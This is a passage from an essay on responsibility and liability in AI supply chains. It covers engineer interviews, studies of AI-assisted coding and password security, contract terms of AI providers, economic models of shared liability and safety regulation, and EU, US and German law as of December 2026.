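Widder and Nafus published their interviews before coding agents were in general use, so some of what they heard may be out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI, published up to August 2025. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, and companies had made the work more routine, so fewer engineers today might say that nobody had ever given them time for it. But many still lacked training and support, and the available tools often didn't fit the products they were working on.

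An engineer who has an agent write code adds another boundary, this time within a single job. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them use an AI assistant for a realistic task. The task descriptions didn't mention the security risks involved. According to the main results, all 14 left security out of their first instruction to the assistant, although one passage puts the number at 12. Several had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

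Two of the 14 caught a flaw that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the assistant's code accepted any user number sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included attacks that flood a service with traffic, which he hadn't considered. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would find a problem.

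Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. Their observations fit that conclusion, but they had no group working without AI, and programmers neglected security long before these tools existed. The sample was small, and one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same code at work. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer, more capable model might address security without being prompted. Still, the study shows that ignorance alone doesn't explain the engineers' silence about security. They had the knowledge and control that the translation engineer thought belonged to others, but most of them didn't use it.

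### The accountability horizon

The missing knowledge is harder to get from another company. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain. A company generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but often no one further along. Its knowledge has gaps even within the horizon, as when the clinic knows who made its model but not how they tested it.

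Dividing the work between companies is a serious problem for risk assessment, which requires both the provider's knowledge of how a system was made and the deployer's knowledge of how people will use it. When the provider updates the model, some of what the deployer had learned about it goes out of date. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably, and they question laws that depend on such assessments.

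A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that several companies in a chain can each add instructions, but each sees only its own. If the provider tells the model to give times in UTC and the clinic tells it to use local time, neither company could find the conflict by rereading what it wrote.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes who has a stake in AI supply chains and works through an invented hospital case. A company improves its speech-to-text model overall, but the new version mistranscribes some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's model uses to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions get worse, doctors respond too slowly, and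 several hospitals drop the product. The speech company may not know that the sepsis company exists. The paper calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the supplier can blame how customers used its part and the customers can blame the part.

They then vary who owns each part. If one firm owned every part, it could trace and repair the fault, though it might hide the fault from the hospitals or blame them for it. If one firm owned all the models but not the records system, the records company could watch for changes from its place in the middle. If every part came from a separate firm, a hospital could switch to another sepsis model, but the new one might rely on the same faulty transcripts. The case is hypothetical and isn't based on interviews, but it makes it plausible that what engineers can see depends on ownership and incentives as well as on how they divide the code.

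Companies can see further along the supply chain by tracing how data moves between them, asking new customers what they intend to do, as banks must, and monitoring their services for misuse. Cobbe and colleagues warn that customer checks and monitoring reach only a step or two. Researchers also have trouble seeing the whole chain, and Cen and colleagues describe the empirical record of who supplies whom as underdeveloped.

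### What gets lost along a longer chain

Passing information down the chain doesn't fully solve the problem, because some kinds of information deteriorate on the way. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues study a hiring tool whose maker must explain its decisions. One company's software reads the résumé, another's scores the candidate, and the hiring tool uses the score. Each company can probe only its own model, so it estimates how much that model's output changes when an input changes slightly. To explain the final decision, the companies multiply these estimates, following the chain rule of calculus.

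Each estimate contains some error, and multiplying combines the errors. For a straight chain of d models, with E_d as the expected squared error of the explanation at the upstream end and E₁ as the error at the downstream end, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues prove that

E₁ ≤ A^(d−1) · E_d + B · (1 + A + A² + … + A^(d−2)).

A and B depend on how noisy the estimates are, and A also depends on how strongly each model reacts to its inputs. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain if A is greater than 1 but levels off if A is less than 1, so a long chain of stable models with good estimates may still work.

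Suppose each company's explanation is a single number, with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 10% of the true value. After five companies, the standard deviation of the combined error is √(1.01⁵ − 1), or about 23%. If it were 50% for each company, the combined error would have a standard deviation of √(1.25⁵ − 1), or about 143%, making the explanation nearly worthless.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. As chains of models grew longer, or as each model drew on more suppliers, the direction of the combined explanation differed more from the one that someone with access to the whole system would have found. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would have to change more to get a different decision. Real hiring tools are far larger, so the simulations support the direction of the effect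 but not its size.

The loss comes from restricted access. A company that could send enough test cases through the whole chain could explain the final decision directly, without combining anyone's estimates. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues assume that companies won't do this, because each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of paid queries. Their proof doesn't establish their broader suggestion that the result is a warning about information of any kind. A notice that the date format has changed, for example, can pass through five companies word for word, although somebody along the way may not think it worth forwarding.

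### Does ignorance excuse upstream engineers?

The upstream engineers' reasoning amounts to an argument:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew about it and could control it.
2. Upstream engineers neither know about nor control what happens downstream.
3. So upstream engineers are not responsible for harm downstream.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control is too strong as stated. Causal responsibility and liability don't always depend on both, and moral blame depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, since otherwise anyone could escape it by not looking. Control also comes in degrees. One participant's team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of its software that made it easy to turn a tool for finding faces into one for identifying people. Customers could still build the identification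 tool, but they had to do more of the work themselves. Reed and colleagues accordingly propose allocating responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, which allows for partial shares.

The claim that upstream engineers lack knowledge and control is partly true. The provider's engineers knew nothing about the clinic, but they knew before anyone else that the date format was about to change, and their company decided when to change it. The claim is also more plausible for an individual than for an employer, since a junior engineer may be unable to delay a release or contact customers, while the company can do both.

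The same argument would excuse the clinic's team, who can't see inside the model or control when it changes. If partial ignorance and partial control excused everyone, nobody would be responsible for harms caused by how components interact, and the problem of many hands would have no solution. This is a reason to doubt the argument, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong, because some harms may be nobody's fault.

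Another objection is that people can choose not to know. The virtual reality engineer was glad to have managers between himself and the users. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers arrange their supply chains to keep control of their technology while avoiding legal accountability, partly through contract terms. Companies have also used distance as an excuse for not answering for their suppliers. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) describes how Nike at first disavowed conditions in the factories that made its shoes, then accepted responsibility under public pressure. When critics said in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic material for ChatGPT, OpenAI answered in part that a subcontractor managed their pay and mental health. The Nike case suggests that a company can accept more responsibility without first taking over its suppliers.

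Engineers are not always to blame, however, for what they didn't try to find out. An engineer who reads no connector code may be using modularity as Parnas intended. Whether ignorance excuses depends on how much effort it would have taken to find out, and on whether the engineer had reason to think there was something to find. Anyone who opened the client's videos could see the garment workers' long days, so a colleague who declined to watch them would have a weak excuse. A provider would need far more effort to learn how thousands of customers process dates.

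Defenders of upstream engineers can correctly reply that nobody can foresee every use of a general tool, and Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about providers. But the provider, like the clinic's team, could have foreseen a type of failure without foreseeing each case. It could have predicted that some customers' software would depend on the old date format. It could then have announced the change and kept the old version available for a while, without knowing who the customers were or what they did.

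The argument therefore excuses upstream engineers from a duty to prevent every harm downstream, but not from telling others what they know about their own part or making inquiries that take little effort when they have reason to expect trouble. For the maker of a truly general procedure, such as the academic in the interviews, those duties may require very little.

### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus base their own answer on located accountability, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied how technology companies keep designers apart from users. Under this approach, people don't have to predict every outcome, but they answer for what they can see and do from their own position and build working relationships with those who see other parts. It differs mainly from ethics checklists in this respect, since checklists often give every engineer the same questions as if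 each could see the whole system.

Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put the idea into practice. The most modest keeps modularity and lets each company add to a model card as the card passes along the chain. In the booking example, the provider would write that dates may now include a time in UTC, and the tool builder would add that its connector converts times to local time. The clinic's team could then read both facts on one page, but somebody would still have to notice what they imply together. Naming the person who writes each part would help, since the engineers interviewed often weren't sure who had the authority to answer.

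A more ambitious version would strengthen the links between companies. Customers would routinely question suppliers, as buyers of physical goods do, and each would warn the other about problems. If another clinic had already seen its bookings move by a day, it would tell the provider, which could then warn the rest. But suppliers might not answer candidly. Widder and Nafus cite a study in which founders of AI startups hid their ethics work from investors who didn't want them to admit limitations.

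In the most radical version, developers give up modularity as far as possible and build software with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus's example is a patient intake form that a team led by the anthropologist Mary Gray developed with community health workers in North Carolina. The team met with the workers weekly for 19 months and every two weeks for another six months. Such a project can reveal problems that no model card would mention, but few companies would be willing to spend two years developing a form.

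No one appears to have tested located accountability in a controlled study. Widder and Nafus call their proposals hypothetical, and the North Carolina project had no comparison group. Controlled experiments are also rare in the wider field. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Researchers therefore know much more about how engineers describe their responsibilities than about what would change what they do.

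The idea also fits some parts of the chain better than others. A tool builder with a dozen clinics as customers could talk to each one before changing its connector. A model provider with thousands of customers can't have a working relationship with them all. Many of the people its model affects are also customers of its customers, whom it can't see. The provider would have to rely on public notices to reach these people and on deployers to pass their complaints back up the chain.

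## Contracts and legal liability between companies

A model provider has a contract with each of its customers, even if it has thousands. These contracts and the law determine who pays when a composite system fails. They may also affect who prevents the failure, if the company that would have to pay can reduce the risk.

### What each contract passes on

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive the model "as is", with no promise that its outputs are accurate. The customer must decide whether the outputs suit its purpose and when a person should review them. Neither side can recover lost profits or other indirect losses from the other, and neither has to pay more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses when an outsider sues. Anthropic indemnifies paying customers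 only against claims that they have infringed intellectual property. Customers indemnify Anthropic against claims about the data they supply and about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

OpenAI's terms are more generous in some ways and stricter in others. In the May 2025 version of its business contract (OpenAI issued a newer one in December 2025), OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and it lifts the 12-month cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct. But customers must cover outsiders' claims related to any application they build, even if the customers have broken no rule. OpenAI promises notice of an update only if the update materially reduces what the service can do. In the booking example, the new date format did not reduce what the service could do, so a clause like this would not have required the provider to warn the clinic.

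Both companies also limit their intellectual property indemnities when a customer combines the model with other companies' technology. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the combination. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a more broadly worded exception for any output that a customer uses with outside products, which describes almost every output of a composite AI system.

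Tool builders get even less protection. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a company that connects an app to ChatGPT is solely responsible for the app, must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to it, and can recover at most $100 from OpenAI. The app also must not handle protected health information, so the clinic's tool builder could not offer its calendar connector through ChatGPT. Users connect outside apps at their own risk. If they let one of OpenAI's agents act for them, OpenAI makes them responsible for supervising it and for its actions.

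Open-source tool builders usually have no paying customers to make promises to. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, uses the MIT license, according to the security company Snyk. This license lets anyone use the code for free and disclaims all warranties and liability. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* policy for reporting security flaws excludes those in other companies' components unless LangChain itself needs a specific fix.

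A technical standard can also pass on responsibility. The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles, and it recommends that developers build consent and access controls themselves. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that a major revision in July 2026 moved further critical security work to developers and platform operators. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had already warned that the standard had gaps to close before anyone could safely use it where security is critical. A clinic therefore can't conclude that its connector is safe just because it follows the standard.

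Companies that work more closely with patients do much the same. Abridge, which sells software that transcribes medical visits, makes clinicians solely responsible for getting patients' consent to the recording. Atlantic Health's *Virtual care platform terms of use* define "AI tools" to include agents and anything the hospital group adds or modifies later, so patients accept terms that cover tools they haven't seen.

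| Terms | Promise about quality | Most the company will normally pay | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to business customers | None for outputs | 12 months' fees | Checking outputs, and claims about the customer's data or forbidden uses |
| OpenAI to business customers (May 2025) | The service matches its documentation | 12 months' fees | Checking outputs, and claims about the customer's application |
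| OpenAI to app developers | None | $100 | All responsibility for the app, and claims about it |
| MIT license to anyone | None | Nothing | Every loss from using the code |

Suppose the clinic pays its provider $500 a month and the wrong bookings cost it $50,000. If the contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, however large the harm, the clinic could recover at most $6,000. It would also have to show that the provider had broken a promise or some other duty, which would be hard when the new dates were in a valid format. A clinic that clicks "I agree" can't negotiate better terms, as large customers often can.

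The patients never agreed to this contract. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that contracts between companies do not bind consumers or regulators (analysis summarized in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). The clinic may therefore owe its patients the full amount and recover little of it from its suppliers.

### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, a party now often called the least-cost avoider. That party will prevent the accident if prevention costs less than the loss and accept the loss otherwise, which minimizes the total cost to everyone.

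Suppose wrong bookings will cause an expected loss of 60, and only one of the three companies can run a test that prevents it, at a cost of 40. Running the test saves a net 20 overall. If the companies split the loss equally, that company's share is only 20, so it won't spend 40 on the test. If it bears the whole loss, it will run the test, because spending 40 saves it 60. It will run the test only if it bears more than two-thirds of the loss.

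A negligence rule can have the same effect. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Under this rule, the company would owe 60 if it skipped the test and nothing if it ran the test. But a court would have to determine afterwards which company could have run which test, and at what cost.

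Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in 1972 by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. In an AI supply chain, that party may not be the company that can test most easily. The clinic could make a trial booking in a few minutes, but the provider knows when one is needed.

### Bargaining, insolvency and hidden information

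The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who the law first makes bear a loss. In the example with equal shares, the company that can run the test would lose 20 by doing so, while the other two would save 20 each. They could therefore pay that company between 20 and 40 in total and leave all three better off.

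The deal is fragile, though. Both of the others have to contribute, because either one paying alone would use up its entire saving, and each would rather the other paid. The test saves only 20 overall, so the companies would drop the idea if lawyers and negotiations cost more than that. The clinic may not even know who makes the connector its software depends on, a limit on visibility that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

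Insolvency weakens the incentive to test even when the law places the whole loss on the right company. An expected loss of 60 might be a 1% chance of losing 6,000. If the company that can run the test has only 3,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is 30 and it skips the test. Testing would be worthwhile only if the company had more than 4,000 to lose. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer charged less to companies that test, but insurance at a flat price would remove the incentive altogether.

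A liability cap reduces a company's expected payment, much as insolvency does. If the company has 10,000 but its contract limits what it owes to 1,000, its expected payment is 10. Unclaimed losses also reduce the expected payment. If only half of the losses led to a claim, a company with no cap and enough money to cover its liabilities would expect to pay 30. Unclaimed losses are likely in the booking example, because few patients would sue over a wasted afternoon.

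A different problem arises when the clinic can't tell which updates are risky. Suppose the clinic bears the whole loss and a quarter of the provider's updates change a format. Each of those updates causes an expected loss of 60, and the others cause none. Without notice, the clinic never tests, because a test costs 40 and the average loss per update is 15. If the provider announced format changes, the clinic would test only those updates, at an average cost of 10 per update. The notice would save 5 per update, but a provider with capped liability gains little from giving it. So even when the clinic bears the loss, it will test only if someone has a reason to warn it of format changes.

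### Why sharing a loss weakens every incentive

The discussion so far has assumed that only one company could prevent the loss. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied the harder case in which several people must each make an effort, nobody can observe anyone else's effort, and they share only the joint result.

Suppose each of the three companies can run a different test for 15, and each test prevents 20 of the total expected loss of 60. All three tests are worth running:

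| What the companies pay | Tests run | Cost of tests plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays a third of any loss | None | 60 |
| One pays the whole loss | One | 55 |
| Each pays an amount equal to the whole loss | All three | 45 |

No other way of dividing the loss would get all three companies to run their tests. If one company skips its test, the loss rises by 20, and nobody can tell which company was responsible. To deter all three, each would have to pay at least 15 more when this happens, or 45 in total, but the extra loss to divide is only 20.

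Holmström proved a general version of this result. Let company i pay sᵢ(L) when the loss is L. The company will make the efficient effort only if each extra dollar of loss costs it a full dollar, so that sᵢ′(L) = 1. But if the n companies' payments add up to exactly the loss, then s₁′(L) + s₂′(L) + … + sₙ′(L) = 1. With more than one company, these conditions can't both hold.

Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider, so that the companies' payments no longer have to equal the loss. A government could collect fines on top of compensation. In the last row of the table, companies that ran no tests would pay 180 in total, with 60 going to patients and 120 to the state. These payments would give companies more reason to hide failures and would bankrupt small companies sooner. The outsider would also profit from accidents if it kept the money.

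The theorem assumes that nobody can observe effort. If a court or auditor can check which companies ran their tests, each one can face a penalty for skipping its own. Reliable test records therefore help investigators and also make it possible to hold several companies responsible without weakening each one's incentive to test.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that develops a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use, as the clinic's software team does. The provider sets the system's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. In the model, safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share.

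In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If p is the level the provider reaches, s is the final level, and they split revenue equally, their profits are

provider: s/2 − p²

specialist: s/2 − (s − p)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. The last two columns below show what each earns in that case and under four sets of minimum levels:

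| Minimum safety level | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

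A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety even though the product was already above it. The provider realizes that if it adds nothing, the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone to stay in business. So the provider stops contributing, which loses it a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its own work. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, in the worst case by nearly a quarter. Lower minimums have no effect, because the provider would lose too much revenue by stopping.

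Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire. They also prove that a minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. The 1.00 in the fourth row shows that a strict rule for the specialist alone can raise safety a great deal but leaves the specialist with no profit.

Minimum safety requirements for both companies can increase safety and raise both companies' profits. Without a rule, the companies might like to promise each other more safety work, but the specialist would gain by doing less once the provider had done its share. The rule makes both promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

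The result depends on revenue rising with safety. If customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the provider may do little safety work, and a weak rule for the specialist would have little to displace. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out accidents and lawsuits. It gives a reason to watch for providers cutting back safety work when a law tightens their customers' duties, but it doesn't show that current rules have lowered safety.

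### The law in December 2026

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. A clinic in Lisbon whose own team built a booking assistant would be the "provider" of that system, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. The clinic would also be the "deployer", because it uses the system. The company that trained the underlying model would be the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

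| Role under the Act | Main duties toward the rest of the chain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, and agree in writing with component suppliers on the information and help they will give | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
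| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and report serious incidents | The same dates |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate with that company, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

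The Act would do little about the wrong bookings. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and emergency triage but not ordinary appointments. The model's documentation must describe the format of its outputs, but this probably means broad types such as text or images, not how the model writes a date. Makers of free, open-source tools are also exempt from making written agreements with the companies that use them. A clinic could therefore know least about the connector, which converted the times.

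#### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI software used over the internet. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a likely defect or causal link.

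The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to escape that claim. A maker can't defend itself by saying the product was sound when it first went on sale if the defect came from an update under its control.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so it wouldn't compensate a patient for a wasted trip. It might apply if the delay made an illness worse. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the product.

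The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies for careless use of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the renewed calls for legislation after incidents with AI agents.

#### The United States

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act on their own, and Congress is drafting bills. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain, especially for companies that develop models.

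Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, blaming the computer. But defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that another company was at fault, so the law doesn't settle how the provider, the tool builder and the clinic should divide a loss.

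A US court allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company's screening software acted as an agent of the employers using it. PYMNTS notes that this could make the supplier directly liable, not just the employer. The court hasn't yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

#### The German ruling on Google

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves. A warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore protect a company less than it expects, at least when the company publishes the output under its own name.

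The ruling could still change on appeal. It is also of little help with supply chains, because Google both made the model and ran the search service, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. An earlier case is more relevant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honor a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The customer had to deal only with the airline, regardless of who had supplied the software.

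### Whether liability changes engineering

Economists have rarely studied how liability affects AI engineers, so most of the evidence comes from other products and from privacy and security law. This evidence shows that companies respond to liability, but often by changing something other than how safely they build.

Making an upstream company liable can lead people downstream to take less care, as a study of small aircraft shows. In 1994 the US Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes on either side of that limit in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) and found that accidents became about 14% less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night, and filed more flight plans. The study concerns how people used existing planes, so it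 can't show whether liability had made manufacturers design better ones.

Liability can also drive suppliers away. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other suppliers then placed restrictions on selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that implant patenting fell sharply, while the suppliers' patenting of such materials didn't change significantly. Patents don't measure safety, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous. Still, a model provider that faced large claims from clinics might stop serving them instead of testing its model for clinical use. OpenAI already states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

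The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has made companies change their systems as well as their documents. It took effect in 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues compare European companies with similar American ones and estimate that, two years after the law took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data than they would have without it. Engineers had to delete data or stop collecting it. This should leave less data to steal, although the study didn't measure breaches.

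Other changes were more procedural. Martin Degeling and colleagues tracked thousands of popular European websites for *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies* (2019). When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, 62% had cookie notices, up 16 percentage points from January. The researchers concluded that the web had become more transparent but that users still lacked workable ways to refuse tracking.

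Only one of the security studies here found a reduction in harm. American states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when a breach had exposed their data. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassing notices, but people who received a notice could also protect themselves, for example by watching their bank accounts. The estimate doesn't show how much each contributed.

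A visible precaution can also fail to reduce harm. Many of the same state laws exempt encrypted data, which gives hospitals a reason to buy encryption software. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicized data losses at hospitals that used it, and an increase in losses from insider fraud and missing equipment. Encryption doesn't prevent fraud by employees who are entitled to read the data, and staff may become less careful with laptops they believe are secure.

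These studies measure companies, so they don't show how legal risk affects engineers' work. A company's lawyers might respond to a new liability by asking for a trial booking after every model update, or by rewriting the disclaimer. Making managers personally liable is a separate way to influence that choice. To find out whether liability had improved the clinic's safety, a researcher would need to count wrong bookings after each update, because counting signed test reports would measure only paperwork.

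### Providers, deployers or both

The best argument for putting the main burden on providers is scale. If 1,000 clinics each spend $40 on a test that would reveal the same model fault, they spend $40,000 in total. A provider that could find the fault for $400 would save nearly all of that, and its correction would reach every clinic at once. Providers also decide when to update a model, know its limits best, and can usually afford to pay claims. This argument is strong for faults in the model itself and for unannounced changes, but weak for harms that depend on how a customer uses the model, since the provider would be paying for choices it can't see. Suppliers like DuPont withdrew under those conditions.

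Deployers are the easiest companies for victims to find, and they choose whether to use AI at all. Schneier argues that companies are liable for their human staff's mistakes, so excusing them when they replace those staff with AI would reward them for using unreliable systems. Deployers also know their users and can stop a product that is doing harm. In theory they could demand safer models and recover losses from suppliers, but a clinic can't inspect the model or negotiate the provider's standard terms, and it can recover no more than a year's fees. If deployers bear all the liability, providers have little reason to tell them about risks.

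Joint liability lets a patient collect the full amount from any company at fault, which then seeks contributions from the others. The patient doesn't have to divide the blame among the companies in the supply chain, and can still be paid if one of them goes bankrupt. Joint liability also suits failures like the wrong bookings, which no single component caused. But companies that expect to pay only a share will each do too little to prevent failures, which is the problem Holmström identified. The richest company may also end up paying for the others' mistakes.

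That weakness is smaller if each company also has a separate duty that a court can check. Reed and colleagues would divide regulatory responsibility along similar lines, but would still leave primary responsibility with the organization using the AI. Laufer and colleagues' model also supports duties for both companies, as long as the minimum for the deployer isn't too weak.

For the booking assistant, a court could check whether the provider gave notice of the new format, whether the tool builder disclosed the time conversion, and whether the clinic made a trial booking. The clinic would compensate patients first and then recover the money from a supplier that had failed in its duty. The right to recover would be worth little if the supplier's contract capped it at 12 months' fees, so a law creating this right would also have to restrict such caps.

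## Explicit instructions and codes of ethics

Laws and contracts place duties on companies, but someone still has to tell an engineer at the clinic to make a trial booking. That instruction is a specific duty because it names a particular risk or action. A general duty, such as avoiding harm, covers a whole class of conduct, and engineers have to work out what it requires. Experiments with programmers suggest that specific duties change behavior much more than reminders of general ones, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

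### Storing passwords with and without an instruction

A website shouldn't keep its users' passwords in plain text, because anyone who steals the database can read them. Programmers should instead hash each password, which means running it through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They should also add random characters, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different results. Free, ready-made code does both.

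In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues asked 20 computer science students in Bonn to write the registration code for a social network. Each student worked alone for up to eight hours and could look up anything online. Ten were told to store the passwords securely, while the other ten believed the study was about how easy some Java tools were to use. None of the ten without the instruction protected the passwords at all. Of the ten with it, seven hashed them, and four reached 6 points on a 7-point scale, which corresponds to good industry practice.

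Half of each group used Spring, a software framework that includes code for hashing and salting passwords. Three of the five students who had both Spring and the instruction reached 6 points. None of the five who had Spring without the instruction used its password code, so access to the tool alone did not help them.

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) enlarged the sample to 40 students. Of the 20 who received the instruction, 14 tried to protect the passwords. Two of the 20 without it tried, and both gave up. The sample includes most of the first 20 students, so the result isn't an independent confirmation.

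Many students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). The researchers returned 18 submissions that contained plain-text passwords and asked for secure storage. Fifteen of those 18 freelancers had not originally been instructed to store the passwords securely.

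Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated the task in 2024 with 80 freelancers, who could use AI assistants. These freelancers knew that they were taking part in research, which had made no difference in an earlier replication. The table counts only first submissions and leaves out one freelancer from 2019 who suspected a study:

| Participants | Hashed without the instruction | Hashed with it | Reached 6 points without the instruction | Reached 6 points with it |
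|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Freelancers, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Freelancers, 2024 | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

The 2019 comparison may exaggerate the effect of the instruction, because the freelancers who accepted a job that mentioned security may have been more comfortable with security to begin with. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the offer when it mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. The students' results don't have this problem, because the students had signed up before they saw the task.

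Using an AI assistant did not replace an explicit instruction to store passwords securely. Of the 20 freelancers in 2024 whose only special instruction was to use AI, 17 first submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. A current coding agent might hash passwords without being asked, and then this task would no longer show the effect of the instruction.

### Whose job security was

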